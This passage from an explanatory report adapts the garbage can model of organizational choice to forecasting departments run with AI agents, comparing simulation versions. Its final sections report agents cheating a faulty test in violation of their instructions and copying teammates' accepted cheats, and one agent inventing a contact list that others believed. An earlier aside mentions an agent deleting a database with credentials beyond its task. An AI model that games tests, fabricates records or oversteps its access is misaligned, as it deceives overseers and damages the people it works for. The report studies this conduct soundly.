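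The full Fortran rule changes some of this. If a release opens every period, each problem in period 2 has a deficit of 1.54 at the first release and 2.2 at the new one (the starting value of 1.1 plus its own 1.1), so both problems stay. Each agent has a deficit of 1.54 at the first release and 0.77 at the new one (1.1 minus its own 0.33), so it moves. The agents approve the second release and every later one by oversight, because those releases have no problems attached. The problems remain attached to the first release, which stays open.

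If a release opens every second period, the agents solve the problems one period later under the Fortran rule than under the plain deficit. In period 3, each agent compares 0.88 at the first release with 0.77 at the second and moves to the second. The agents approve the second release by oversight, return to the first in period 4 because nothing else is open, and finish it in period 5.

If a new release starts with a deficit of 0 instead, since it has no problems attached, the plain deficit reverses the result for releases that open every second period. The second release opens in period 3 with a deficit of 0, so everything leaves the first release, whose deficit is 0.88. The same thing happens in period 5, and the faults are never fixed. Under the Fortran rule, the problems stay with the first release (0.88 against 1.1), but the agents leave in periods 3 and 5 and don't finish until period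 6.

| A release opens | Starting value | With the plain deficit | With the full Fortran rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every period | 1.1 | Problems never solved | Problems never solved |
| Every second period | 1.1 | Solved in period 4 | Solved in period 5 |
| Every second period | 0 | Problems never solved | Solved in period 6 |

The agents have the same energy and face the same two faults in every row, so how often choices open can determine whether they solve anything. But a starting value with no obvious meaning in a real company can also determine this, and a forecaster who rebuilds the model from a verbal description could easily get that value wrong.

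Several people have converted the program for modern software. Inamizu produced an Excel version. Smarzhevskiy (2019), in *Garbage can model Excel reconstruction*, provides another, with notes that match its most complex passages to lines of the Fortran. Smarzhevskiy also found that the model behaves unstably under heavy load when both structures are unsegmented, so a forecaster working under those conditions should change the inputs slightly to see whether the results hold. Smarzhevskiy's *Garbage can model*, written for the simulation tool NetLogo, is the easiest version to watch as it runs. However, it opens each choice at 0, omits the adjustment for participants' own energy, and allows only equal energy, so it will not always match the 1972 results.

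### What the 324 runs produced

The simulation combines three access structures, three decision structures, three energy distributions and three loads, which gives 81 kinds of organization. Cohen and colleagues ran each kind four times, pairing each of two random arrival orders for choices with each of two for problems, for a total of 324 runs. On average, a run ended with 1.0 choice unmade and 12.3 problems unsolved.

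Those averages give equal weight to all 81 kinds, including some that no company would adopt, so they are not a forecast for any real organization. The differences between kinds are more useful. This table gives the share of completed choices that solved at least one problem.

| Access structure | Light load | Moderate load | Heavy load | All loads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsegmented | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
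| Hierarchical | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Specialized | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| All three together | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

Resolution is most common with specialized access, where flight is impossible because each problem can attach to only one choice. The figures count only the choices the organization made, so a high share of resolution doesn't necessarily mean that it solved many problems.

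The 0.38 for light load and unsegmented access is an average over three decision structures with very different results. If any participant can work on any choice, each period brings one choice and two problems that need 2.2 units of energy in total, and the participants supply 5.5 × 0.6 = 3.3. They solve both problems in the period they arrive, so all ten choices are resolutions and no problem remains by period 10. For the average to be as low as 0.38, resolution under the other two structures must have averaged below a tenth.

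Under moderate load, two new problems need 4.4 units of energy, more than the 3.3 available in one period, so the first choice stays open with a deficit of 1.1. The next choice also opens with a deficit of 1.1, but each participant subtracts his or her own energy from it, so all of them leave the first choice. In the runs Cohen and colleagues reported for an organization of this kind, the share of resolutions fell from 1.0 under light load to 0 under moderate load. Near such a threshold, a modest error in estimating how hard problems are could change the forecast from a department that solves every problem to one that solves none.

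A heavier load also slowed the organization down. The total time the ten choices stayed open rose from 19.5 periods under light load to 32.9 under moderate load and 46.1 under heavy load. Participants switched between choices more often, from 60.9 times per run to 63.8 and then 76.6. The share of decisions made by flight or oversight rose from 0.45 to 0.70, then fell to 0.64.

One kind of organization, with unsegmented access and specialized decisions, stayed stable as the load changed. Any problem could attach to any choice, but each participant worked on only one choice. According to Cohen and colleagues, this organization made virtually all its decisions, used little energy, and solved "virtually no problems". A company that gives each agent one narrow role but lets anybody attach a complaint to any ticket would have roughly this structure.

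### Important choices and late problems

In runs with a hierarchical access or decision structure, the organization was less likely to solve problems when it made important choices than when it made unimportant ones. If one of the five most important choices was among the first five to open, the organization made it by flight or oversight 86% of the time, compared with 54% for one of the five least important. For choices that opened later, the figures were 65% and 60%.

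The access rules suggest a simple explanation for the 86%. In a hierarchical access structure, only problems 1 and 2 can go to choice 1, and they can also go to the other nine choices. If both are at other choices, choice 1 has no problems attached and can be made by oversight. Cohen and colleagues connected this result with important choices in real organizations that "often appear to just happen", but "important" in the model means little more than "restricted", so the 86% is better evidence about meetings with a tightly restricted agenda than about high-stakes decisions.

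The most and least important choices were the most likely to go unmade. The organization failed to make 14% of the three most important choices and 12% of the three least important, but only 5% of the four in the middle.

With hierarchical access, the simulated organization solved 46% of the important problems that arrived early, 44% of the important ones that arrived late, and 48% of the unimportant ones that arrived early, but only 25% of the unimportant ones that arrived late. These figures suggest that problems do badly when they are both unimportant and late. Cohen and colleagues drew a broader conclusion, that important problems are more likely to be solved and that early problems do better than late ones. A forecaster predicting which kinds of problem are most likely to be left over should look first for minor complaints that arrive when a department is busy.

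### Active problems and waiting problems

An unsolved problem can be active, meaning attached to an open choice, or it can be waiting for a choice it is allowed to go to. Cohen and colleagues called the first condition "problem activity" and treated it as a rough measure of potential conflict. They called the second condition "problem latency". For each condition, they counted the periods every problem spent in it and added up the counts.

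Segmenting access tends to turn active problems into waiting ones. The results include two kinds of organization that differ only in access, both with moderate load, a hierarchical decision structure and equal energy. Problems spent 200 periods active and 30 waiting under hierarchical access, compared with 78 active and 151 waiting under specialized access. The totals are almost identical, at 230 and 229.

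Changing the access rules in this case doubled the share of choices that solved a problem, from 0.31 to 0.62, but problems remained unsolved for about as long overall. Choices also stayed open longer, for a total of 39 periods instead of 28. A manager who looked only at arguments in meetings would think the reform had worked very well, because most of the remaining problems were no longer attached to any meeting.

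Segmenting the decision structure tends to have the opposite effect. If the organization with specialized access also restricts each participant to one choice, active time rises from 78 to 158 periods and waiting time falls from 151 to 127. Choices stay open for 83 periods instead of 39, because participants can't use spare energy on other choices.

In the lightly loaded organization where any participant could work on anything, participants solved each problem in the period it arrived, so total active time and total waiting time were both zero. This is an exception to Cohen and colleagues' statement that they never observed a structure that kept both low by solving problems quickly. The trade-off between active and waiting time applies once problems arrive faster than participants can solve them.

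### Adding AI agents to the inputs

The 1972 model has no setting for AI agents. A forecaster has to work out which inputs the agents change, and by how much.

It is reasonable to treat an agent as a participant that adds a limited amount of energy, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) compares this limit to the limited attention and memory that lead people to divide work among themselves. But a company can run many copies of an agent at the same time, and the simulation lets a participant work on only one choice per period. Each running copy should therefore count as a separate participant, with its energy set to zero in periods when it isn't running. The program allows this because it stores a separate energy figure for each participant in each period.

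If agents also find usable answers faster, the solution coefficient should rise. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 would increase the original organization's effective energy from 66 to 88. But the coefficient applies to everyone, so a forecaster who thinks only the agents have improved should raise the agents' energy instead.

The coefficient is also the model's only representation of solutions. Fioretti and Lomi note that keeping it constant amounts to assuming that the organization has a single solution and uses it for every decision. This is a serious limitation for organizations that use many agents, where the best reason to think the theory fits is that solutions are plentiful and easy to produce. The program can represent agents that solve problems more quickly, but it can't represent an organization adopting a developer's unused approval tool because it was available when a decision came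 up.

Agents may also add problems, because they report faults that nobody had noticed and some of their changes cause new ones. Suppose the 1972 organization has a moderate load, in which 20 problems need 44 units of energy in total and 66 units of effective energy are available. It then adds ten agents with the same average energy as its people, which doubles the effective energy to 132. If the number of problems triples to 60, they also need 132 units. The net energy load rises from −22 to 0, which is a heavy load, even though the workforce has doubled.

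Net energy load can mislead when an organization grows. If the number of problems only doubles, they need 88 of the 132 available units of energy, so the net load is −44. In the 1972 simulation, a net load of −44 was light because problems needed a third of the available energy. Here they need two thirds, the same share as before the agents arrived. To compare organizations of different sizes, a forecaster should divide the energy needed by the energy available.

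Agents also open more choices, including tickets, pull requests and approval requests. In the original runs, one choice opened per period for ten participants. If agents open five per period, participants will have more chances to leave difficult work for something that looks nearly finished, as they did in the releases example. Choices can multiply quickly, as they did for the 80 agents that built a computer game. The forecaster should count only the tickets and requests that require a decision, because automatic notifications are not choice opportunities.

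Agents often widen the access structure or the decision structure. The first widens when an agent can attach a complaint to any project's queue, and the second when an agent can use credentials for systems outside its task, as in the deletion of PocketOS's database. The two changes need separate inputs because their effects differ. Across all the 1972 runs, 58% of completed choices solved a problem under specialized access, compared with 26% under unsegmented access. But when the load was light, letting every participant work on every choice produced the best result in the whole set.

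The energy distribution in which important people have the least energy may describe the human managers of a saturated department. Participant 1 would be a head of department with 0.1 units of energy per period, and the participants with the most energy would be agents that work all day. This is an interpretation, and the 1972 paper contains no evidence for it. Cohen and colleagues explained the distribution by outside demands on important people's time and by differences in motivation.

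In a hierarchical decision structure, only this manager can work on choice 1. The manager's effective energy is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 per period, or 1.2 over the whole run. Under light load, that is enough to solve one problem if choice 1 opens at the start. Under moderate or heavy load, it is not enough to solve any, so the manager can make the department's most important choice only by flight or oversight. If the distribution were reversed, the same manager could supply up to 12 units.

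The comparison exaggerates how little a busy manager can do. Energy in the model represents effort, not authority, and the program has no approval step and no way for a manager to stop a bad proposal with a one-line message. If the decision structure lets agents work on a choice, they can close it without energy from a person.

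## Which version of the simulation to use

A forecaster could put these inputs into the 1972 program, but it has flaws that can change a forecast. Other models represent things the program leaves out, such as separate solutions, people's preferences and generative AI. The best choice depends on what the forecaster wants to know.

The best-known criticism of the program appeared in the *American Political Science Review* in 2001. Bendor and colleagues argued that the verbal theory was too weak a foundation for scientific progress and that the program was incompatible with the theory. They called for a fundamental overhaul. Johan Olsen, who co-wrote the 1972 paper, replied in the same issue.

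### Participants that move together

The lockstep that Bendor and colleagues criticized is clearest when participants may work on any choice, and it is very unlike the shifting mix of people and problems in the verbal theory. Fioretti and Lomi explain that the participants all end up acting like a single participant. In the product group with 40 projects, the program could send every agent to whichever project was nearest completion, then move them all to the next.

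This makes the unsegmented case simple enough to solve with algebra. Smarzhevskiy did so for an organization of any size under light, moderate and heavy loads.

Olsen replied that the design was deliberate. It conveys that people in organizations often move from one choice to the next, keep meeting the same problems and never solve them. That may well be a common experience, but a program that forces people and problems to move together can't show that it follows from the theory. Fioretti and Lomi accept the criticism for this reason, although they think Olsen was right about the pattern.

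The joint movement is also less complete than their summary suggests. Inamizu (2006), in *Re-examination of “garbage can model” using multi agent simulator*, found that decision makers moved together under unsegmented structures, but problems did so only occasionally. For example, under the full Fortran rule, the two agents approving releases both went to each new release while the two problems stayed with the first.

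While showing the simulation to a manager, Inamizu concluded that the same joint movement could be observed in the manager's firm. This gives Olsen some support, but one conversation about one firm is weak evidence, especially when the manager had just seen the pattern in the simulation.

Inamizu also found that decisions depended on timing under hierarchical structures, whereas earlier studies had assumed this happened under unsegmented ones. A forecaster studying the effect of moving a contract renewal from March to May should therefore enter the department's real access rules rather than leave everything unsegmented.

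The criticism doesn't apply equally to all 81 kinds of organization in the 1972 results. In 27 of them, the decision structure is specialized, so each participant has only one choice to work on and can't follow anyone else.

Participants also move together less when their energy is unequal, because the program adjusts for each participant's own energy, and this adjustment is larger for some than for others. Suppose several participants are at a choice with a deficit of 1.0, and another choice has a deficit of 1.3. A participant who supplies 0.6 units compares 1.0 with 0.7 and moves, while one who supplies 0.06 compares 1.0 with 1.24 and stays.

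Herding, in which many participants or problems move to the same choice opportunity at the same time, may be more realistic for AI agents than for people. Copies of one agent that read the same list with the same instructions could easily all pick the same ticket. But a company can prevent this by making agents claim tasks before starting them, as Anthropic did with a shared database for the agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

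A forecaster should find out whether the department has such a system, then run the program twice, once with its usual rule and once with some participants choosing at random among their available options. In the laboratory test by Knudsen and colleagues, most people followed the usual rule but some did not. If the two forecasts differ widely, herding causes the difference, and the forecaster needs evidence about how much herding to expect.

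### Choices made with nobody present

Energy spent on a choice still counts after the participants leave, so if all the problems leave too, the program closes the choice with nobody there to make it. According to Fioretti and Lomi, Bendor and colleagues considered this an especially serious flaw.

It occurs in the releases example with the plain deficit. In period 2, both problems and both agents move to the second release, and the first release closes with nobody working on it.

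If the forecaster requires at least one participant to be present when a choice closes, the first release stays open. It has received 0.66 units of energy and needs none, so its deficit is −0.66, the smallest available, and the problems and agents return to it in period 3. They go back and forth between the first two releases until period 7. By then the agents have spent 2.64 units on the first release, more than the 2.2 it needs, and they solve both problems.

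| Closing rule | Releases approved by the end of period 7 | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 6 | 0 |
| A participant must be present | 1 | 2 |

Adding one condition reverses the forecast, but under the full Fortran rule that condition would change nothing in this example, because the agents are always present at the releases they approve.

Energy in the program can sensibly be read as attention. If a committee has discussed a contract for two months and the people with complaints have gone elsewhere, somebody can sign it without further discussion. But somebody still has to sign it, and a simulation in which choices close by themselves doesn't help a forecaster predict who that will be. The original rule better describes software that merges a change automatically once the last reviewer withdraws an objection.

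Another possible defence is that the program was only an illustration of the theory. Its flaws would then damage the theory less, but this defence doesn't help a forecaster, who has to rely on the program's numbers.

After converting the Fortran program to Excel, Inamizu confirmed in *Garbage Can Code* (2015) that the program sometimes makes choices with no decision maker present. Inamizu also noticed that a new choice starts with an energy requirement of 1.1 before any problem has reached it, perhaps to prevent such empty decisions. This starting value may therefore be just a programmer's patch, even though it can change a forecast.

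Inamizu also found that the program failed to detect the three decision styles, so the forecaster has to keep a separate record of the problems attached to each choice. That record should also include who was present when the choice was made.

### Solutions as separate objects

The 1972 program's lack of separate solutions is harder to fix, so Fioretti and Lomi built a new simulation in 2008.

Their model has four kinds of object: participants, choice opportunities, solutions and problems. By default, all of them move at random over a grid whose opposite edges are joined. Each participant has an ability, each solution an efficiency and each problem a difficulty. Fioretti, in *The Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, sets out what happens when they land on the same square in a later version of the program:

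- If a participant, a choice opportunity and a solution meet and no problem is there, the organization makes a decision by oversight.
- If at least one problem is there too, the program adds up the participants' abilities and multiplies the total by the efficiency of the best solution. If the result is at least as large as the total difficulty of the problems, the organization makes a decision by resolution.
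- If the result is smaller, everything on the square is stuck. When another choice opportunity arrives, the most difficult problem leaves with one of the opportunities. The participants who remain may then be able to decide.

The approval tool that a developer wrote for another purpose fits easily into this model as a solution. It moves around until it meets a choice and somebody to make it, whether or not there is a problem for it to solve.

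Fioretti and Lomi use "flight" for the departure of a problem, which is not itself a decision. If a decision is then made with no problem left, they count it as an oversight, whereas Cohen and colleagues would call it a decision by flight. The expense-software contract that two people signed after the complaints had moved elsewhere would therefore count as an oversight on the grid. Fioretti's program counts the oversights that follow a blocked decision, and a forecaster can use that count as the number of decisions by flight in the 1972 sense.

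Fioretti and Lomi's main runs used 100 participants and 100 solutions. Over the first 100 of 200 steps, 200 choice opportunities and 400 problems arrived. Every participant had an ability of 1.0, every solution an efficiency of 1 and every problem a difficulty of 1.5, so it took two participants to solve one problem. Fioretti and Lomi then checked eight conclusions they drew from the 1972 paper.

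| Conclusion from 1972 | Result on the grid |
|---|---|
| Most decisions solve no problem | Confirmed |
| An organization's efficiency depends on how difficult its problems are | Confirmed |
| Some problems stay unsolved for a long time under every structure | Confirmed |
| Participants keep meeting the same problems | Confirmed |
| The most important choices are the least likely to solve problems | Confirmed |
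| The choices left unmade are mostly the most and least important ones | Not confirmed |
| Organizations solve the most important problems first | Not confirmed |
| The effects of access and decision structures can't be separated | Not confirmed |

The failure of the seventh conclusion affects forecasts of which problems will be left unsolved. In the 1972 results, minor problems that arrived late were the least likely to be solved, but "important" problems there were defined as the ones that could be raised in more choices. A forecaster should therefore predict that minor complaints will be left unsolved only if the department lets them be raised in fewer choices.

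The fifth conclusion still holds for a similar reason. Fioretti and Lomi found that the least important choices solve more problems because every participant and every problem can reach them. The model's access rules are enough to produce this result, though Fioretti and Lomi suggest that problems are solved on the shop floor while top managers mostly decide by oversight.

### Why decisions by oversight dominate on the grid

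Fioretti and Lomi found that oversights outnumbered resolutions under every setting they tried. They attribute this to three objects being much more likely to meet than four.

A rough calculation places 400 problems and 100 participants at random on a grid of 1,000 squares. When a participant, a choice opportunity and a solution meet, the chance that no problem is on the same square is (1 − 1/1000)^400, or about 67%. Every meeting without a problem produces a decision by oversight.

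Solving a single problem immediately also requires a second participant, and only about 5% of the squares with one participant have another. As a result, 1% to 2% of the meetings solve a problem immediately, and nearly a third get stuck.

Oversights are still almost twice as common as immediate resolutions on a more crowded grid. With the same numbers on 200 squares, only about 13% of meetings have no problem, but only about 7% lead to an immediate resolution, because squares now often hold several problems and too few participants to solve them.

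The result is therefore nearly an assumption of the model. It is also stronger than the original finding, since the 1972 program had some settings in which most decisions solved a problem. The grid's share of oversights is not a sound estimate for a real department, because it depends on the number of squares, which corresponds to nothing in a company.

Random encounters between problems and choice opportunities are a particularly poor description of a ticket system. When a customer reports wrong dates on invoices and an agent opens a ticket, the problem creates the choice opportunity, so the two are linked from the start. The grid better describes contract renewals, regular meetings and routine software updates, which come up whether or not anybody has a complaint.

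The grid can still help a forecaster reason about what happens when solutions become easy to produce. Decisions by oversight and by resolution both require at least one solution, so adding solutions makes both more frequent without necessarily changing the balance between them. If agents produce ten times as many tools of the same quality, the department may make many more decisions while the share that solves a problem stays about the same.

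Fioretti and Lomi also tested Olsen's claim that people keep meeting the same problems. They started with 200 of each kind of object, allowed no new arrivals, and removed choice opportunities, solutions and problems once they had been part of a decision. About 63% of participants' encounters with problems were repeats, compared with 13% for choice opportunities and 16% for solutions.

So the pattern can appear without lockstep, which Olsen's critics had doubted. Part of the difference comes from the rules about what leaves the simulation. Any decision uses up a choice opportunity and a solution, but a problem leaves only when participants solve it. The rule about problems is realistic, though, because a broken log-in stays broken until somebody fixes it.

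Most flights on the grid led to no decision. Similarly, if an agent moves a complaint from one ticket to another, the first ticket may stay open because other complaints are still attached to it. Counting transfers would therefore overestimate the number of decisions by flight.

The two models give opposite results for restricting where problems can go. Hierarchical and specialized access reduced the number of unsolved problems in the 1972 results, but restrictions sharply increased it on the grid. The likely reason is that the 1972 program sends a problem directly to a choice it may enter, while a problem on the grid has to reach one by chance.

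The 1972 program is the better guide for a forecaster if software sends each complaint straight to the correct queue, and the grid is better if a complaint gets there only when somebody happens to know whom to ask.

### Passing problems to colleagues

Participants can also get out of a difficult decision by giving the problem to somebody else. *Passing the buck in the garbage can model of organizational choice* (Fioretti, 2009) added this option to the grid. It was a working paper, which Fioretti and Lomi published as a journal article the following year. If one participant is stuck on a square and a second arrives, the less able of the two takes the most difficult problem away. The one who stays may then be able to decide.

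Fioretti found that postponing decisions and passing problems on, though selfish, need not harm the organization as a whole. Most decisions still solved no problem, and participants still met the same problems repeatedly. Participants solved only a few problems, generally at low levels of the hierarchy, so Fioretti concluded that top executives need not be good problem-solvers.

The finding is relevant to departments where agents hand tickets to one another, but those departments may do the opposite of what the model assumes. The model gives the hardest problem to the least able participant, whereas many companies escalate hard tickets to a more capable agent or a person. Participants in the model also have no memory, so a handover can't lose what an agent has learned about a fault. A forecaster should check who receives transferred tickets and what information goes with them before assuming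 that transfers are harmless.

The program is still changing. Fioretti (2026), in *The Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, released version 4.1.0 in August. This version fixes several bugs, most of which affected decisions involving several agents (the model's term for its moving objects), and adds a setting for span of control. Simulations of departments that put several AI agents on one ticket would depend heavily on that code. Rerunning the basic settings in the new version is safer than comparing new results with the 2008 figures.

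According to the 2008 paper, nobody could predict how garbage can processes would behave in much larger organizations. In *Analysis of Organizational Decision-Making from Cost-Time Performance Perspectives*, Ando and Tsurusaki (2025) have since examined size in what they call the Active Garbage Can Model. In small organizations, structure and a narrower range of work for each decision maker both made decision making more efficient. In large organizations whose decision makers managed a wide range of work, structure reduced efficiency further.

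A product group where six managers are responsible for 40 projects and dozens of agents may be closer to the second case. If so, adding a hierarchy to control the agents could slow decisions. But Ando and Tsurusaki measured performance by cost and time, and a manager might accept slower decisions if they solved more problems.

### People who want different things

Inconsistent preferences are one of the three properties of an organized anarchy, but neither the 1972 program nor the grid includes preferences. Participants differ only in how much effort they can supply and where they may go. The lack of preferences is a serious omission for the product group, whose managers often disagree about priorities.

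*Chance, Preferences, and Predictions in Garbage Can Theory* (Bendor and Shotts, 2012) presents three models in which chance affects decisions and people have preferences but limited rationality. Decisions can look chaotic in the short run, but over time they form testable patterns. These patterns depend on how much people's preferences conflict, where they focus their attention and how often they make errors.

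A simple, invented case shows how a simulation can produce a forecast. Three managers want to test each software release for 2, 5 and 8 days respectively. Two of them, chosen at random, attend each week's meeting and settle on the midpoint of their preferences. The result is equally likely to be 3.5, 5 or 6.5 days. Nobody can predict next week's decision, but over many weeks the decisions average 5 days, with a standard deviation of 1.2 days.

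| Change to the invented case | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 days | 1.2 days |
| Less conflict: the managers want 3.5, 5 and 6.5 days | 5 days | 0.6 days |
| Different attention: the manager who wants 8 days always attends | 5.75 days | 0.75 days |
| Errors: a random mistake with a standard deviation of 1 day | 5 days | 1.6 days |

If AI agents attend meetings in the managers' place, attention is the input most likely to change. An agent representing the cautious manager can attend every meeting, which would raise the average amount of testing without changing anyone's preferences.

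Bendor and Shotts also examined whether timing alone could create order, as garbage can theory is often taken to claim. Only one of their three models generated such order internally, and only when people's preferences were also creating some order. This weakens one of the theory's main attractions for forecasters, that they can use it without first finding out what people or agents want. In a department where managers strongly disagree, a forecast based only on timing and workload may miss much of the pattern in its decisions.

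### Data scientists and generative AI

A few researchers have begun adding AI to the garbage can model. Joshi and Chakraborty's *AI in the Garbage Cans* focuses on the people who build AI systems. It draws on research at three large banks from 2018 to 2020, including 67 formal interviews and 600 hours of observation and informal interviews. Bank managers tended to start with a problem and look for a solution, while data scientists tended to start with patterns in the data, which gave them solutions to problems the bank might have.

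In this simulation, a group of managers and data scientists works on each problem. Each person has a score from 0.5 to 1.0 for how strongly they favour one approach, and sometimes a manager thinks like a data scientist or the reverse. Differences within and between the two camps waste some of the group's energy. The simulation also removes a random amount of energy to represent other inefficiencies.

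Across the five problems in the published results, conflict wasted 3.7 to 8.5 units of energy, only about 1% of the effective energy, which ranged from 735 to 787 units. Random waste was larger than the waste from conflict in four of the five. The results don't show whether the groups solved their problems. These figures give little reason to think that conflict matters much, although Joshi and Chakraborty conclude that organizations need to manage it carefully.

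This first model contains no AI. Joshi and Chakraborty described two ways to add it. AI could be a tool that helps managers and data scientists search for solutions, or it could work alongside them and decide for itself where to search and which problems to take on. The second version would be much closer to a department full of AI agents.

*Data Scientists in the Garbage Cans* (Joshi, Chakraborty and Zbaracki, 2025) instead makes generative AI a mediator. Its simulation includes data scientists, who reason from data, and domain experts, who follow a procedure from problem to solution. In four phases, it examines how these ways of reasoning affect which problems, solutions and choice opportunities come together.

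Adding data scientists led to fewer decisions by resolution and more by oversight and flight. When Joshi and colleagues stopped tying people's ways of reasoning to their roles, decisions became more novel, but coordination became harder, and decisions were less effective when people were poorly aligned. Generative AI helped people converge when their diversity was moderate but not when it was extreme.

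The first result is a warning that adding skilled participants can lower the share of decisions that solve a problem. A forecaster could apply the last result to a company that uses a chatbot to summarize both sides of a dispute between its finance and engineering teams. The chatbot may help if the teams already agree on most things.

We can learn little from either result about a saturated department, because the AI in the model is a mediator that only brings people's views together to help them reach a decision. The agents in a saturated department are participants that open tickets, bring their own solutions and close the work, and they may also add to the problems. The model has no equivalent of an agent that approves 200 changes overnight.

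As of early December 2026, no published garbage can simulation appears to use language-model agents as participants. For now, a forecaster has to represent AI agents as participants in one of the older models and use other evidence to decide how those participants should behave.

### Matching the version to the question

The 1972 program is still a reasonable starting point for most forecasts about a ticket system, provided the forecaster repairs it. The repaired version should record every problem that was ever attached to a choice and require a participant to be present at closing, unless software actually closes the work by itself. The forecaster should also run it with different starting values and with less herding. A result that holds under all these changes is much more credible than one from a single run.

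Three results hold in the 1972 program, on the grid and in the version where participants pass problems on: most decisions solve no problem when results are averaged over many settings; participants keep meeting the same problems; and choices at the top of a hierarchy solve fewer problems than those at the bottom. Joshi and colleagues' results are compatible with the first, but they concern changes in the mix of decisions. Bendor and Shotts studied different outcomes, so their models don't test these three results. Percentages from one version can't be applied to another.

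| Forecasting question | Version to use | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| What share of closed tickets will have solved a problem? | The repaired 1972 program | Small changes in load or starting values can reverse the result |
| Will the department adopt tools that solve no problem? | The grid model of Fioretti and Lomi, in version 4.1.0 | Compare settings, and ignore the absolute share of oversights |
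| What happens if agents can hand problems to one another? | The version by Fioretti with passing | It gives the hardest problem to the least able participant |
| How much will decisions vary when managers disagree? | The models by Bendor and Shotts | The forecaster has to find out what the managers want |
| Will more structure help as the department grows? | The model by Ando and Tsurusaki | Efficiency means cost and time, which may not match problems solved |
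| Will AI help managers and data scientists agree? | The model by Joshi and colleagues | The AI mediates and does not do the department's work |
| How many of the agents' proposals can people review? | A queueing model | It needs arrival rates and review times from the department's records |

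## Setting the model's inputs from experiments with AI agents

Every version of the simulation depends on numbers and rules, such as the solution coefficient of 0.6, that were chosen without data on AI agents. Experiments on groups of agents can now replace a few of these guesses and suggest which way to adjust others. The experiments were about markets, cheating, mathematics and a simulated town, so their results have to be translated into the model's terms, and some translate badly.

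### Taking the first offer

Under the 1972 movement rule, participants compare all the open choices in every period. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) found that agents may barely compare their options. They built a simulated market at Microsoft in which some agents bought restaurant meals or contractors' services for customers and other agents sold them for businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they ran each experiment five times.

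When a search listed three identical businesses, their order on the list had little effect on the strongest models' choices. The order in which businesses replied had a much larger effect, with agents accepting the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepting the third. GPT-4.1 favored the first proposal least, but even in its best result it chose the first 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

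Taking the first proposal did the customer no harm if the others were no better, so these rates alone don't show that agents would pass over a better offer. Another result suggests that they sometimes do. When searches returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit, after subtracting the prices they paid, fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted unsuitable businesses and then accepted their early proposals. All these models are more than a year old, so the effect may be smaller now.

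This finding suggests that agents compare and switch between choices less than the movement rule in the 1972 program assumes. A forecaster can represent this by making some participants stay with a choice until it closes and then take the first open choice they find.

That change can improve the forecast for the organization. Under the 1972 rule, the two agents that approve releases never fix the search page or the log-in when a release opens every period. If they stay with the first release instead, they finish both repairs in period 4, while newer releases wait for approval.

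The grid model's program always uses the best solution on the square, but an agent with the same habit may use a worse one. Suppose three tools are available, with efficiencies of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. An agent that takes the first to arrive gets an average of 0.6 instead of 0.8 if the order is unrelated to quality. If the worst tool arrives first and the best last, the average is 0.51 at GPT-4.1's rates, assuming that it chose the second proposal whenever it chose neither the first nor the third. The forecaster therefore needs to know whether the tools that agents produce fastest are also the worst.

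### Copying other agents

The best evidence on how agents choose what to work on is informal. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) describes the AI Village, where 27 agents now work eight hours a day towards goals that last one to three weeks. The agents share a group chat, and every few weeks they choose their own goals. Kozobarich calls the Village a field site, not a controlled experiment.

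Carrigan (2026), in *Why we need a machine sociology #4*, quotes the project's report on 2025. When the agents were competing at computer games, they announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games. The copiers scored higher than they would have alone. When the organizers repeated the exercise without letting the agents share through the chat, each agent stuck with the first game it started. Copying also did harm when one agent invented a list of 93 contacts for an event, every other agent came to treat it as real, and the group wasted more than eight hours.

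These episodes suggest that agents stay put when they can't see one another and follow one another when they can. If so, herding would depend partly on what a company lets its agents see, a factor the 1972 program doesn't represent.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured copying under much tighter control, with 17 preregistered experiments, six commercial models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one automatic test was wrong, so honest work failed it. They were forbidden to cheat the test and told to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' earlier work.

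Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, and a single one produced most of the effect.

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in view | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
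| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. When honest agents said nothing, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time. Part of that gap may come from the problems themselves, because a problem that tempts one agent to cheat also tempts its neighbours. The experiments that changed only the record are better evidence that agents copy cheating when they see it.

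The result suggests more herding in the movement rule for most of the models Vaid tested. But the agents were copying a method, not moving to the same choice opportunity, and they had an unusually strong reason to copy because honest work could not pass. A forecaster could therefore treat 94% as an upper limit. For a department that uses a model like GPT-5.6 Luna, the forecaster could sensibly run the simulation once with nine in ten participants following the crowd and once with far fewer. For a department that uses Claude Opus 5.5, a run with no copying is just as plausible.

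The habit of cheating faded when a new agent took over. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent continued from the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. If a company starts a new copy of the agent for each ticket, the forecaster can reset herding to a low level for each one.

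### How structure affects errors

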